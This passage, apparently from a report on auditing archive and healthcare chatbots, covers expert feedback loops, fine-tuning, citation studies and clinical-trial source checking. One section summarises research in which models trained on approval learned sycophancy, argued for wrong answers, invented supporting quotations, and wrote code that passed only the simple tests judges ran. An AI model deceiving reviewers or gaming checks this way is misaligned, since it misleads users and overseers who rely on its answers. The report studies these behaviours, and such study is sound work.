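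The effect of these changes on the figure's faithfulness is unknown. Curators review its answers before public use, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether searching the archive keeps those answers faithful to the record. They write that someone would have to annotate responses systematically against their sources to find out. This is the same work as marking an answer claim by claim. Close to 5,000 visitors talked with the figure in its first two weeks, so there would be many answers to mark. Research on visitors' transcripts needs an ethics review or an exemption, but the library's own staff could ask the questions instead.

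### Approved answers

Experts tire of correcting the same answer, so some developers save the corrected version and reuse it. *CataractBot* (2024) describes one such system, a chatbot for cataract patients. Doctors check and correct the chatbot's answers during the day. At 8 p.m., a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and corrected answers, marks which ones to keep, and edits them if necessary. At 3 a.m., a program adds the approved answers to a document of expert answers, which the model is instructed to prioritise.

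The spreadsheet is a good record, and its entries are easy to delete. The harder problem for an auditor is that the approved answers are among the chatbot's sources. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) reports that the reviewing expert approved about 71 percent of the answers, after editing roughly half of those. The expert made factual corrections to 7.6 percent of answers, and most of these reflected doctors' personal preferences. For example, when someone asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor advised waiting a month, and the reviewing expert changed this to "around 3 weeks".

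Disagreements between doctors also got into the stored answers. One doctor approved an answer that allowed patients to wash their hair after ten days. Another corrected the wait to two weeks, and the reviewing expert added that correction too.

A checker who compares the chatbot's answer with the passages it received will mark "around 3 weeks" as supported, because the passage contains those words. But the passage is a doctor's opinion and may not match any document the hospital has issued. Expert entries therefore need a label that lets the auditor leave them out. De Silva's system labels expert corrections by storing them as a separate document type, so an auditor could check each claim against the original documents alone.

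### How Lighthouse produces its expert answers

The civil rights chatbot Lighthouse uses a more elaborate process. Aydin and colleagues worked with the papers of John Henry McCray, a South Carolina newspaper publisher who co-founded the Progressive Democratic Party in 1944. They chose ten topics and, for each, wrote five objective questions with one clear factual answer and five subjective questions that called for judgement.

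Five people work on each answer to a subjective question. Three history graduate students each write an answer, using the McCray papers and what they already know. A history scholar then combines the three into one. To keep anyone from grading their own version, a different expert scores the result for accuracy, comprehensiveness and readability.

One question was whether McCray needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party. The first student's short answer was "Yes", and the second student explained that the state's Democratic Party excluded Black people from its conventions and primaries. The third wrote "Not necessary, but effective". The combined short answer was that yes, the party was essential to increasing Black political participation. The evaluator gave it 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness, and said it was far too short, but didn't mention in the comment that it left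 out the third student's disagreement. Only someone who has the three original answers can notice this omission, so an institution should save them along with the final one.

None of the three criteria measures whether the McCray papers support the answer. Aydin and colleagues wrote questions that the collection could answer at least in part, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee the finished answers match the documents, because they had little control over which sources the experts drew on. Historians bring years of reading to any question, so an answer may be excellent history and still contain claims that aren't in the McCray papers.

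Lighthouse's design stores each question and answer with information about the answer's source, where the supporting evidence can be recorded. An auditor could use this information to check the expert answers claim by claim before the chatbot gives them to anyone. Each answer would then need to be checked for unsupported claims only once, instead of every time a user asks the question.

### Scoring Lighthouse

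Aydin and colleagues built three versions of Lighthouse. The fine-tuned version is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on the McCray papers and then on 2,000 general questions and answers from a Google dataset. The rule-based version matches a user's question to one of the prepared questions and returns the stored answer with its sources.

The hybrid version first generates an answer with a standard Llama model that had no extra training on the McCray papers. A program then estimates the question's risk, partly from a list of sensitive terms, and the level of confidence in the answer. If the risk is low and the confidence is high, the user gets the model's answer. Otherwise, the system uses the rule-based version. A question with no sensitive terms may therefore get an answer from a model that was never trained on the archive.

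The researchers tested these versions and two comparison models on 50 objective and 10 subjective questions. They scored each answer with six measures of how closely its text resembled a reference answer. Most of these compare words or characters, and one compares embeddings. The objective questions hadn't gone through the five-person process. The reference for each subjective question was the short form of the combined expert answer.

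The rule-based version did best on the objective questions, followed by the hybrid and then the fine-tuned model. The rule-based and hybrid versions also did well on the subjective questions, but the standard Llama model beat the fine-tuned one on these. Aydin and colleagues suggest this is because the fine-tuned model had learned to give short answers, which resembled the reference answers for objective questions but not for subjective ones. They conclude that differences in style can affect such scores more than differences in content.

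The rule-based version had an even bigger advantage, because its developers had set it up with the evaluation questions. If a program's stored answer is also the test's reference answer, the two match perfectly regardless of what is in the records. The score then shows whether the program matched the question to the right entry, but it is little evidence of faithfulness. If the port used "mainly budget cuts" as both its stored answer and its reference, a chatbot that answered "corroded piles" from the inspection report would score badly.

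Even when a chatbot doesn't use stored answers, its text can resemble an expert's and still be wrong. Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 86,000 examples, many with expert-curated answers. The small model scored 0.41 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 scored 0.28. But a personnel expert rated the small model less truthful, at 3.67 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for GPT-4. Only one expert did the rating, and both models are old.

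A fairer test of Lighthouse would use questions that aren't among its stored entries and have checkers mark the answers against the McCray papers. The rule-based version would probably have no answer to many of them. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that this version works well for questions experts have already addressed but doesn't allow exploration.

### Training the model

Fine-tuning on expert-written answers leaves no separate entry to inspect or delete, because every example slightly changes the same weights. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and puts all the changes into a small add-on. Removing the add-on undoes the entire tuning round, so to remove one inspector's comment, they would have to train again without it.

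Retraining on the same examples may not produce the same model. *Using Custom Data to Train and Evaluate Chatbots with Existing AI Tools* (Chhetri, 2026) cites earlier research in which repeated runs gave different results even with controlled hardware, software and settings. An institution therefore needs to save the weights of each release as well as the training examples, or an auditor may be unable to reproduce an old answer.

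Chhetri compared fine-tuning with retrieval on documents from a university computer science department. In a review of 30 answers from each method, the sources supported 93.3 percent of the retrieval answers and 26.7 percent of the fine-tuning answers. The comparison was uneven because the retrieval system used a larger model and, more importantly, could search the test documents, which had been kept out of the training data. Chhetri was also the only reviewer. The result shows that a model can't reliably answer from documents it has never seen, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning affects a chatbot that also searches. In the postoperative study, the version with both fine-tuning and retrieval did best.

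Training on preferences requires less writing from the experts. They see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that an expert prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If *A* scores one point higher than *B*, the predicted chance that an expert prefers *A* is about 73 percent. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

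The records don't appear in this formula. They affect the result only if the experts looked at them before choosing. If three inspectors prefer "mainly budget cuts" because they remember it that way, the reward model learns to score that answer highly. It may also learn to give higher scores to answers about money in general, or to confident answers.

Stored records of experts' choices may not show an auditor why the experts preferred an answer. De Silva describes a legal system whose developers turned experts' ratings of relevance, accuracy and compliance into weighted scores for training. If the developers keep only the final score, an auditor cannot tell whether an answer did well because it was accurate or because it was relevant. De Silva also describes ORCHID, a system for classifying high-risk property, which stores reviewers' feedback in a database and links it to the case it concerns.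 Developers can use that feedback in later training, and auditors can still read it.

### One comment on two routes

Suppose a retired inspector from the port reads the chatbot's answer, "corroded piles," and comments, "That's not the real reason. It was mainly budget cuts." The developers could send the comment to an archivist or edit the chatbot's instructions.

The archivist checks the transcription of the 1987 inspection report against the page and finds no errors. She asks the inspector for a signed statement, adds it to the archive as a new document dated 2026, and links it to the report in the catalogue. The chatbot now answers that the 1987 report orders the closure because of corroded piles, and that a retired inspector said in 2026 that budget cuts were the main reason. It cites a document for each claim.

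Users can now read the inspector's statement, see that he made it 39 years after the closure, and decide how much weight to give it. Answers about other piers stay the same. If the port's old accounts turn up and show that the repair money was available, the archivist can link those too.

If the developers edit the instructions instead, they might add the line "When asked about pier closures in the 1980s, explain that budget cuts were the main cause." The chatbot now answers "mainly budget cuts" and still cites the 1987 report. Then someone asks about Pier 7, which closed in 1984 after a ship hit it, and the chatbot attributes that closure to budget cuts too. The inspector never mentioned Pier 7, and none of the experts checked it.

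The developer's note on the change reads "improve pier answers". A year later, an auditor can find the line but can't tell who asked for it or why. Deleting the line should correct the answer about Pier 7, but the answer about Pier 4 may stay wrong if the developers have since saved it as an approved answer or used it for fine-tuning.

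## When expert feedback shapes answers instead of correcting them

The retired inspector who blamed budget cuts for the closure of Pier 4 knew the port well, and he may be right. Many of his other comments have probably improved the chatbot. Helpful and harmful comments look much alike in a list of changes, so an auditor has to check each one to learn how the feedback affected the answers.

### Four outcomes of a comment

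For each comment that changed an answer, the checker determines whether the records supported the old claim and whether they support the new one. This gives four outcomes, shown here with invented examples from the port.

| Old claim | New claim | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Supported | Correction | "The inner piles had corroded" becomes "the inner piles had probably corroded" |
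| Supported | Supported | Change of emphasis | "The port postponed repairs in 1986" becomes "the pier reopened for small boats in 1990" |
| Supported | Unsupported | Move away from the records | "Corroded piles" becomes "mainly budget cuts" |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | One unsupported claim replaces another | "The pier reopened in 1989" becomes "the pier reopened in 1991" |

In the last example, the expert noticed a real mistake, but the replacement was also wrong, since the port's notice gives 1990. Both this outcome and the move away from the records count as shaping if the new claim follows the expert's view or taste.

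A change of emphasis is harder to judge. Both claims in the example are accurate, and the new one is more useful to someone who wants to moor a small boat. But suppose a dozen comments each replace a mention of postponed repairs with something more flattering. Every claim is still supported, but users no longer learn that the port put off the work. The checker should note what each change removed and see whether the removals favour one side. If a missing claim would have changed the answer, the new answer is incomplete and so unfaithful to the records. Words such as "mainly" still need their own label.

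The checker should use the records as they stood before the comment arrived. Otherwise, an approved answer that the developers stored last week could count as support for itself. It also helps to show the checker the two claims in random order and without the comment, because few people like to contradict a retired inspector whose name they can see. Some comments only add or delete a claim, which leaves one claim to label. The report should list those comments separately.

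Auditors should take the new claim from the chatbot's next release, not from the expert's comment, because the comment may have had no effect. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured how systems performed before and after developers added expert feedback, and found almost no improvement with standard search. The systems worked better when the search matched the intent behind a question and the prompt included the corrections it found. The study measures how well a system takes up feedback, not whether the records support that feedback.

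### Two hundred comments

Suppose the port's developers acted on 200 comments over five tuning rounds, and each comment changed one claim. The checker labels 90 of the changes as corrections, 70 as changes of emphasis, 25 as moves away from the records, and 15 as one unsupported claim replacing another. The last two groups total 40, so 20 percent of the comments left an unsupported claim in the chatbot.

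Before the feedback, 105 of the 200 claims were unsupported. Experts corrected 90 of these and replaced the other 15 with different unsupported claims. The feedback also caused 25 of the 95 originally supported claims, about 26 percent, to lose their support in the records. The supported share still rose from 47.5 to 80 percent. This is a real improvement, but the losses can't be seen from the two percentages alone, because 65 corrections and no losses would have produced the same rise.

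Those 25 claims deserve attention first because the chatbot had given answers that the records supported, and the developers may be able to restore each one by undoing a single change. For the other 15 unsupported claims, someone has to look for evidence that may not exist.

Sorting the log by expert and by subject is also worthwhile. Suppose one inspector wrote 60 of the comments and accounts for 20 of the 25 moves away from the records, nearly all of them about closures in the 1980s. A third of his comments removed a supported claim, compared with fewer than 4 percent of everyone else's. He may have a poor memory, or he may know something about the 1980s that no one wrote down. In either case, the port's staff would know to ask him about those closures.

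The log can't show how reliable the chatbot is overall, because experts tend to comment on answers that bother them. A supported share of 47.5 percent before the feedback describes the answers they chose, not the thousands they never read. The log also misses damage to answers that nobody commented on. *RAGAL* (2026), an account of a support assistant at a government agency, describes such damage. The developers trained the search model on about 4,800 pairs of texts from support tickets, which raised recall at 10 for tickets from 0.663 to 0.850 but lowered it for the agency's documents from 0.881 to 0.849. Neither the ticket tests nor casual use revealed the loss, and the developers found it only after building a separate test for documents. A second round of training that included questions about the documents repaired the damage and kept the gains on tickets.

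### Approval and correctness

Experts often check an answer against memory instead of the record, because that takes seconds and opening the record takes minutes. A model trained on their approvals can learn to give answers that match what its reviewers already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. The term usually describes a model that agrees with its user, who has some chance of noticing. A tuned records chatbot would learn to agree with three inspectors and then repeat their opinion to a student who has never heard of them and is less likely to notice.

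Answers can earn approval for reasons other than agreement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long. Their own experiment measured how far approval can diverge from correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.

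In the main task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. In a third experiment, they rewarded a different model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with simple tests.

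The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the first reward model, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 for programs, while correctness barely increased.

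The judges also got worse at catching mistakes. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the first reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The judges spent as much time on the trained model's output as on the untrained model's, or slightly more, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

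Some of the trained model's methods would work just as well on an archive's reviewers. It argued for wrong answers more consistently than the untrained model did, and it picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support them. Both models invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical. In one case the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

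The judges could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide, and most people would need well over ten minutes to read that much text. An inspector with 50 answers to review before lunch is under similar time pressure. But he knows the piers, while Wen and colleagues' judges had no special knowledge of their passages. The researchers did not test people with different levels of skill, so we can't tell from their results how much expertise would have helped. The models they tested are also small and old.

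When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. So the trouble came from rewarding approval, not from this kind of training itself. For a records chatbot, the equivalent would be to reward answers whose claims a checker has confirmed against the records. This takes more work than asking an inspector which of two answers he prefers.

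### Citations and votes

A reviewer who has no time to open the record may still look for a citation. Two large collections of votes suggest different conclusions about how well people judge citations.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where anyone could ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same with questions about scientific literature. Most of their published analysis uses votes from 102 researchers who had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training before voting.

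Both studies predict votes with the formula that reward models use, and add a term for each feature of the answers. A coefficient of zero means the feature had no effect on the vote. A coefficient of 0.29 means an answer one unit ahead on that feature would win 57 percent of the time against an otherwise equal answer.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
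| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On the public website, irrelevant citations were associated with favorable votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Among the irrelevant citations, Miroyan and colleagues found loosely related sources, invented connections, and claims that departed slightly from the source. A citation to the 1987 inspection report after the words "mainly budget cuts" would belong in this group. The researchers who voted in SciArena, by contrast, tended to vote against answers whose citations didn't support them.

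Expertise may not explain the difference, because the two platforms also differ in other ways. SciArena's voters had training, and they read plain text without bullet points or bold type. SciArena gave both models the same papers to answer from, while Search Arena's models found their own web pages. Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so their negative figure could come mostly from citations that contradict the claim. Both studies report correlations and used language models to sort the citations, which Miroyan and colleagues did for only about 800 conversations.

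In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for the variety of sources, the content of the answers and the models that wrote them. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations in largely the same votes, so these small effects evidently depend on what else the analysis controls for.

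Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, in which 31 annotators with or working towards doctorates chose between answers from two models. Answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists were 10.1 points less likely to win for each standard deviation of mismatch. A mismatch here means that the text cites a number missing from the list, or the list has an entry that the text never cites. Readers can notice this without opening any sources, so the result doesn't show that the annotators would have caught a real report attached to the wrong claim. The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges showed no comparable penalty, which is a reason to test a judge model before using it in place of experts.

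So expertise probably helps, but we can't tell from these studies how much. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take shortcuts when they assess citations. A clean test would give experts and lay readers the same answers with some citations swapped. The port can run a small version with the answers it sends its inspectors for review. It would attach the wrong report to 20 of them and count how many the inspectors catch. It should tell the inspectors beforehand that some answers will contain deliberate errors, and keep those answers out of the tuning data. If the inspectors catch only five, their approval is weak evidence that the citations are right.

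### Tuning that weakens reliance on the records

Accurate expert comments can still do harm if the training teaches the model to stop using the records. For example, developers might fine-tune the port's chatbot on the question "Why did Pier 4 close?", the inspection report and the approved answer "corroded piles". The model can learn to produce that answer by taking the reason from the report, or by associating Pier 4 with corrosion and ignoring the report. Both methods give the right answer here, so training on this example does not favour using the report.

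*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) describes this problem in instruction tuning, the training on sample requests and responses that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Many of the samples rely little on any supplied text. Even when a text is supplied, the model doesn't need it if it can already answer from its earlier training. The paper proposes finding and marking the samples in which the model does depend on the text, so that it learns to pay more attention to the text when the mark appears.

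In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with altered documents. They used on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and, at each word, a larger "teacher" model gives its own probabilities for the possible next words. The student's weights are then adjusted to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Both were Qwen3 models, the student with 4 billion parameters and the teacher with 30 billion.

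Their main test used QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. For each question, the researchers changed the one fact that determined the answer, updated every mention that depended on it, and checked by hand that the new version supported only the new answer. They then asked the student about both versions. They measured bypass as the share of a model's correct answers on the original papers that stayed the same after the papers were changed. They also removed the evidence to see whether the student would decline to answer. All figures are percentages.

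| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on altered paper | Bypass | Declines when evidence is missing | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| Standard distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |
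| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 | 65.4 |

Standard distillation gave 3.4 points more correct answers on the original papers, but it also raised bypass by 15.7 points and lowered the share of supported claims by 12.8. Developers who looked only at the first column would miss these losses and choose it. Results on a second set of questions moved in the same direction, with smaller changes in accuracy. Plain fine-tuning on answers, which is closest to what an institution does with its experts' approved answers, had a much weaker effect, raising bypass by only 3.6 points.

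Distillation did the most damage on questions where the student already favoured the original answer before training. It raised bypass by about 5 points where that preference was weakest and by about 20 where it was strongest. This suggests that repeatedly tuning a records chatbot on the same popular question could be risky, because each round may strengthen a preference that the next one builds on. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds, and no human experts took part in the training.

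The last row of the table shows a partial fix. Xu and colleagues trained the student on both versions of each paper, with a different correct answer for each, so that memorising one answer no longer worked. Across two sets of questions and two sizes of student, this training recovered 54 to 66 percent of the accuracy lost on altered papers and kept at least 80 percent of the gain on the originals. The port could do the same with altered inspection reports, but it would have to mark them clearly and keep them out of the archive's search index, as Xu and colleagues advise for their altered papers.

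The researchers got even better results by showing the teacher the exact passage that contained the answer. The student then got 60.6 percent right on the original papers and 52.6 percent on the altered ones, and bypass fell to 14.8 percent, below its starting level. Institutions that tune on expert feedback could use the comment form to ask experts to mark the line in the record that supports the new answer, and developers could use that line in training. Nobody has shown that this works with human experts in place of a teacher model, but the marked line would help the auditor either way.

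Other research suggests that models usually follow the supplied text over what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of the five models it tested followed a single supplied source 94 to 100 percent of the time when the prompt didn't refer to their prior knowledge. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. When the prompt contained one false sentence, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the untuned models followed it 65 to 87 percent of the time and the tuned ones 22 to 37 percent. But when the same falsehood appeared in a short, coherent biography, all the models followed it at least 88 percent of the time.

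Pandere and colleagues think it is sensible for the tuned models to resist a bare false sentence, and for general use it is. In an archive, though, the record itself may be a bare sentence. The inspector's report on Pier 4 is a few clipped notes, and a model that has learned to distrust brief statements might be more likely to keep its own answer when given those notes than when given a long report. This is a guess, since the experiment used famous facts that the models had learned in their original training.

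A passing mention in the records can also reinforce a wrong answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that models were more likely to keep their own wrong answer if it also appeared somewhere in the supplied document. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the answers overall but did not remove this bias. If tuning has trained the port's chatbot to answer "budget cuts", a remark about the budget in an unrelated paragraph may be enough to make it keep that answer.

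Training can also make a model rely more on the text it is given. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared several methods that train models to follow supplied text, using questions whose passages contained altered facts. One method, Context-DPO, which trains a model to prefer answers that agree with the passage, raised the share of exactly correct answers on simple questions from 49.0 to 76.7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a Qwen model of the same size, the share fell slightly, from 64.2 to 63.9 percent. The study's own method, which detects conflicts inside the model and trains it to attend to them, brought both models above 90 percent. An institution therefore can't predict from the name of a training method whether its chatbot will rely more or less on the records afterwards, and has to test its own release with its own records.

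None of these experiments followed a records chatbot through several tuning rounds with real experts. The evidence on approval comes from hired readers and students, the evidence on citations from web users and scientists, and the evidence on reliance from small models and altered documents. The closest real case is probably the chatbot for cataract patients, where most of the reviewing expert's factual corrections reflected doctors' personal preferences. The 20 percent in the port's log is only an illustration, and the share of comments that would turn out to be corrections at a working archive is unknown.

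### Experts as witnesses

Experts often know things that the records omit or get wrong. The port's retired inspectors may know that its oldest crane dates from 1926, because they saw the maker's plate when they greased it, even though the only record gives 1962. They may also know that inspectors in the 1980s wrote about piles and never about money, because money was the harbour master's business. If so, budget cuts may have contributed to the pier's closure even though the 1987 report doesn't mention them, and a chatbot that keeps strictly to the report repeats the port's official version. This problem is far more serious in the archives of prisons and colonial governments, because the people with the best reasons to dispute those records seldom had the chance to write any.

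On this view, some of the 25 changes that moved the chatbot's answers away from the records made those answers truer. That is quite possible, and the four-outcome test can't rule it out, because it measures whether the records support an answer, not whether the answer is true. An institution that undid all 25 changes and did nothing else would discard knowledge that may not exist anywhere else, and the people who supplied it won't always be available to supply it again.

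But the institution can keep that knowledge without hiding it in the chatbot. Like the port's archivist, it can add the expert's account to the collection as a signed, dated statement. The records then support the claim that a retired inspector blamed budget cuts in 2026, but not the claim that budget cuts closed the pier. An inspector who would type "it was budget cuts" into a comment box might also be more careful in a statement he has to sign.

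A useful statement includes how the person knows what happened. An inspector who sat in the meeting where the port cut the repair budget is a much stronger source than one who heard about it in the canteen. The statement should also include whether the witnesses have talked to each other, because three retired colleagues who have told the same story at reunions for 30 years are closer to one source than to three.

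Adding the statement creates a new search problem. The inspector wrote it in 2026 to explain why Pier 4 closed, so it uses nearly the same words as a user's question. The 1987 report doesn't, so semantic search may well rank it lower. The chatbot could then answer "mainly budget cuts" and cite the statement correctly without receiving the report. The answer would have support for every claim but leave out the only account from the time of the closure. The port can prevent this by linking the two documents so the search always returns them together, and by showing the date of each in the answer.

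Signed statements suit an archive better than a hospital, because a historian can work with conflicting accounts, but a patient who asks when she can use her sewing machine again needs one answer. If a surgeon thinks the handbook is wrong, the hospital should decide whether to change it, and the chatbot should answer from any new edition. Some experts won't sign, perhaps because they still work for the institution or because their account would identify a patient. An unsigned statement with a note explaining why the name is missing is weaker evidence, but users can at least read it, unlike an instruction in the chatbot's prompt.

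Other expert knowledge helps people read the record rather than adding testimony to it, as when an inspector explains a term such as "heavy section loss." These explanations belong in a glossary that both the chatbot and the checkers can use.

Signed statements also make an audit score easy to improve, since anyone can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one by signing a page that says so. Suppose the port's inspectors sign statements covering 18 of the 40 unsupported claims in the log, and the chatbot now attributes each of those claims to the person who made it. The share of comments that left an unsupported claim falls from 20 to 11 percent, although no one has found any new documents from the period. The port should publish both figures and say how many claims rest only on statements it collected after the feedback began.

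## Source checking in clinical trials, medical charts and journal citations

Medical researchers were checking copies against originals long before anyone audited a chatbot, and they have measured how often the copies are wrong and what the checking costs. An institution can use their procedures in its own audit and compare its chatbot's error rate with the rates they found.

### Checking trial data against patients' records

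In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy information from patients' medical records into a database for the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Source data verification means comparing that database with the original records. The sponsor assigns this to a monitor, who is not involved in treating the patients.

Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) report in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* that a British trial's database dated one patient's death 7 September 2003, while the hospital's records gave 7 September 2004. Normally a monitor who found this would raise a query, a written question to the hospital about that one value. Hospital staff would check the record again and either correct the database or explain the difference. If they corrected it, the database would keep both dates and record who made the change and when.

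According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current international standard for trials, a correction should leave the original entry visible, and source records from around the time of that entry should support it. The retired inspector's comment about budget cuts would fail this test, because he made it 39 years after Pier 4 closed. A trial would presumably have to store it as a new entry with its own date, much as the port's archivist did with the inspector's signed statement. Sponsors also shouldn't have exclusive control of the data, because they could then change values without anyone noticing. Someone other than the developers should therefore keep a copy of the port's change log.

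### Why sponsors stopped checking everything

Sponsors used to verify most or all of the values in a trial. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that verification accounts for 25 to 40 percent of a trial's cost. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed trials and found that verification had corrected only 1.1 percent of the values in the median trial. The researchers had a commercial interest in the result, since most worked for drug companies, which pay for the checking, and the rest for a firm that sells trial software. But they attributed to verification any correction made soon after a check unless another query explained it, so they probably overstated its effect.

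A trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 provides a better test. In *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that monitors couldn't visit hospitals during the pandemic. Instead, hospital staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and the sponsor reviewed the incoming data centrally. After enrollment ended, a government funder asked for traditional verification anyway.

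Monitors in a clinical trial checked 340,532 values from 333 patients and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36 percent. The changes moved nine patients' recovery dates by a median of two days and added two previously unrecorded medical problems. None of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each corrected value.

The hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check, and the researchers were assessing a system they had designed. The daily checklist probably also left fewer errors to find. Hamidi and colleagues describe another study that had few controls during data collection, where the errors that verification found would have affected the results.

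In the British cancer trial, monitors verified the important data for all 533 patients. The estimated effect of the treatment on survival stayed the same, but the estimated effect on tumour response fell. Before the check, the odds that a patient's tumour would shrink substantially were 2.45 times as high with the new treatment as with the comparison treatment. Afterwards they were 1.67 times as high, mainly because the data from before and after the check included different scans. Even when both included the same scan, the recorded response differed 13.5 percent of the time. Staff can copy a date of death, but they have to measure and judge a tumour's response. Explaining why Pier 4 closed similarly depends more on judgement than on copying.

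These trials don't show that an archive can safely check less. Trials compare groups of patients, so errors that fall evenly on both groups mostly cancel out. A chatbot's user reads one answer, and if it gives her the wrong load limit for Pier 2, the correct answers other people got don't help her.

The better reason to check selectively is that time is limited and some errors do more harm than others. The current guideline takes this approach, known as risk-based monitoring. Galio (2026) reports in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* that the guideline took effect in the European Union in July 2025 and that the US Food and Drug Administration released its final version that September. Sponsors now decide in advance which data matter most to patients' safety and the trial's results. Monitors check those data against the source and can check samples of the rest, adjusting the samples if they find problems.

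Sponsors rank risks by how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how easily someone would notice it. Ease of detection matters a lot in an archive, because a plausible wrong year is easy to overlook. Where relevant, sponsors also set acceptable limits beforehand. If the data fall outside a limit, sponsors investigate whether the errors have a common cause.

Nobody knows how many errors verification misses. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found none that measured verification's accuracy against the truth. The studies only compared checking methods with each other. In the British trial, the full check missed four ineligible patients, although the original data had shown they were ineligible.

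Hamidi and colleagues warn against reducing verification without knowing what it misses. They cite a review by Cochrane, a medical research network, which concluded with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring was no worse than extensive on-site checking at finding serious problems. But they suspect this may be because extensive checking is itself so error-prone. They illustrate the difficulty of the task with a children's puzzle that has 21 differences between two pictures. The port could plant errors to measure how much its own checkers miss, as it would to test a judge model.

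### A second reader who starts from the chart

A monitor who already knows the value in the database may see what she expects in the record. Chart re-abstraction avoids this problem. Abstraction means reading a patient's chart and filling in a form with the facts a study needs, such as the medication a mother took during pregnancy. In re-abstraction, a second trained person repeats this with the same chart and form, without seeing the first person's answers.

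Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, describe how 30 American research sites checked data copied from medical charts in a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal. Each site had a second reader re-abstract its first three charts and then one in every 25, and it had to stop collecting data until each check was finished. A central office picked the later charts at random, so the first reader couldn't know which ones would be checked. A program compared the two forms and listed every difference. Both readers and staff from the central office then went through the list on a video call, using the chart to find the true value. They counted a difference as an error only if the first reader's entry contradicted the chart.

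Re-abstracting the 215 charts turned up 2,394 differences, but only 573 were errors by the first reader. In the other three quarters, the first reader's entry matched the chart, so an auditor who counted every difference as an error would have reported about four times the true number. About three fifths of the fields on the forms were blank, so the 573 errors amount to about 1.2 percent of all fields, or 3.0 percent of those filled in.

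Before the study began, the researchers set 4.93 percent as the highest acceptable error rate. A site that went over the limit had to repeat the check on three more charts and, if it failed again, retrain its readers. The error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round. The feedback may well have helped, but the study had no comparison group and only sites with many charts reached the later rounds, so practice or differences between sites could explain some of the fall.

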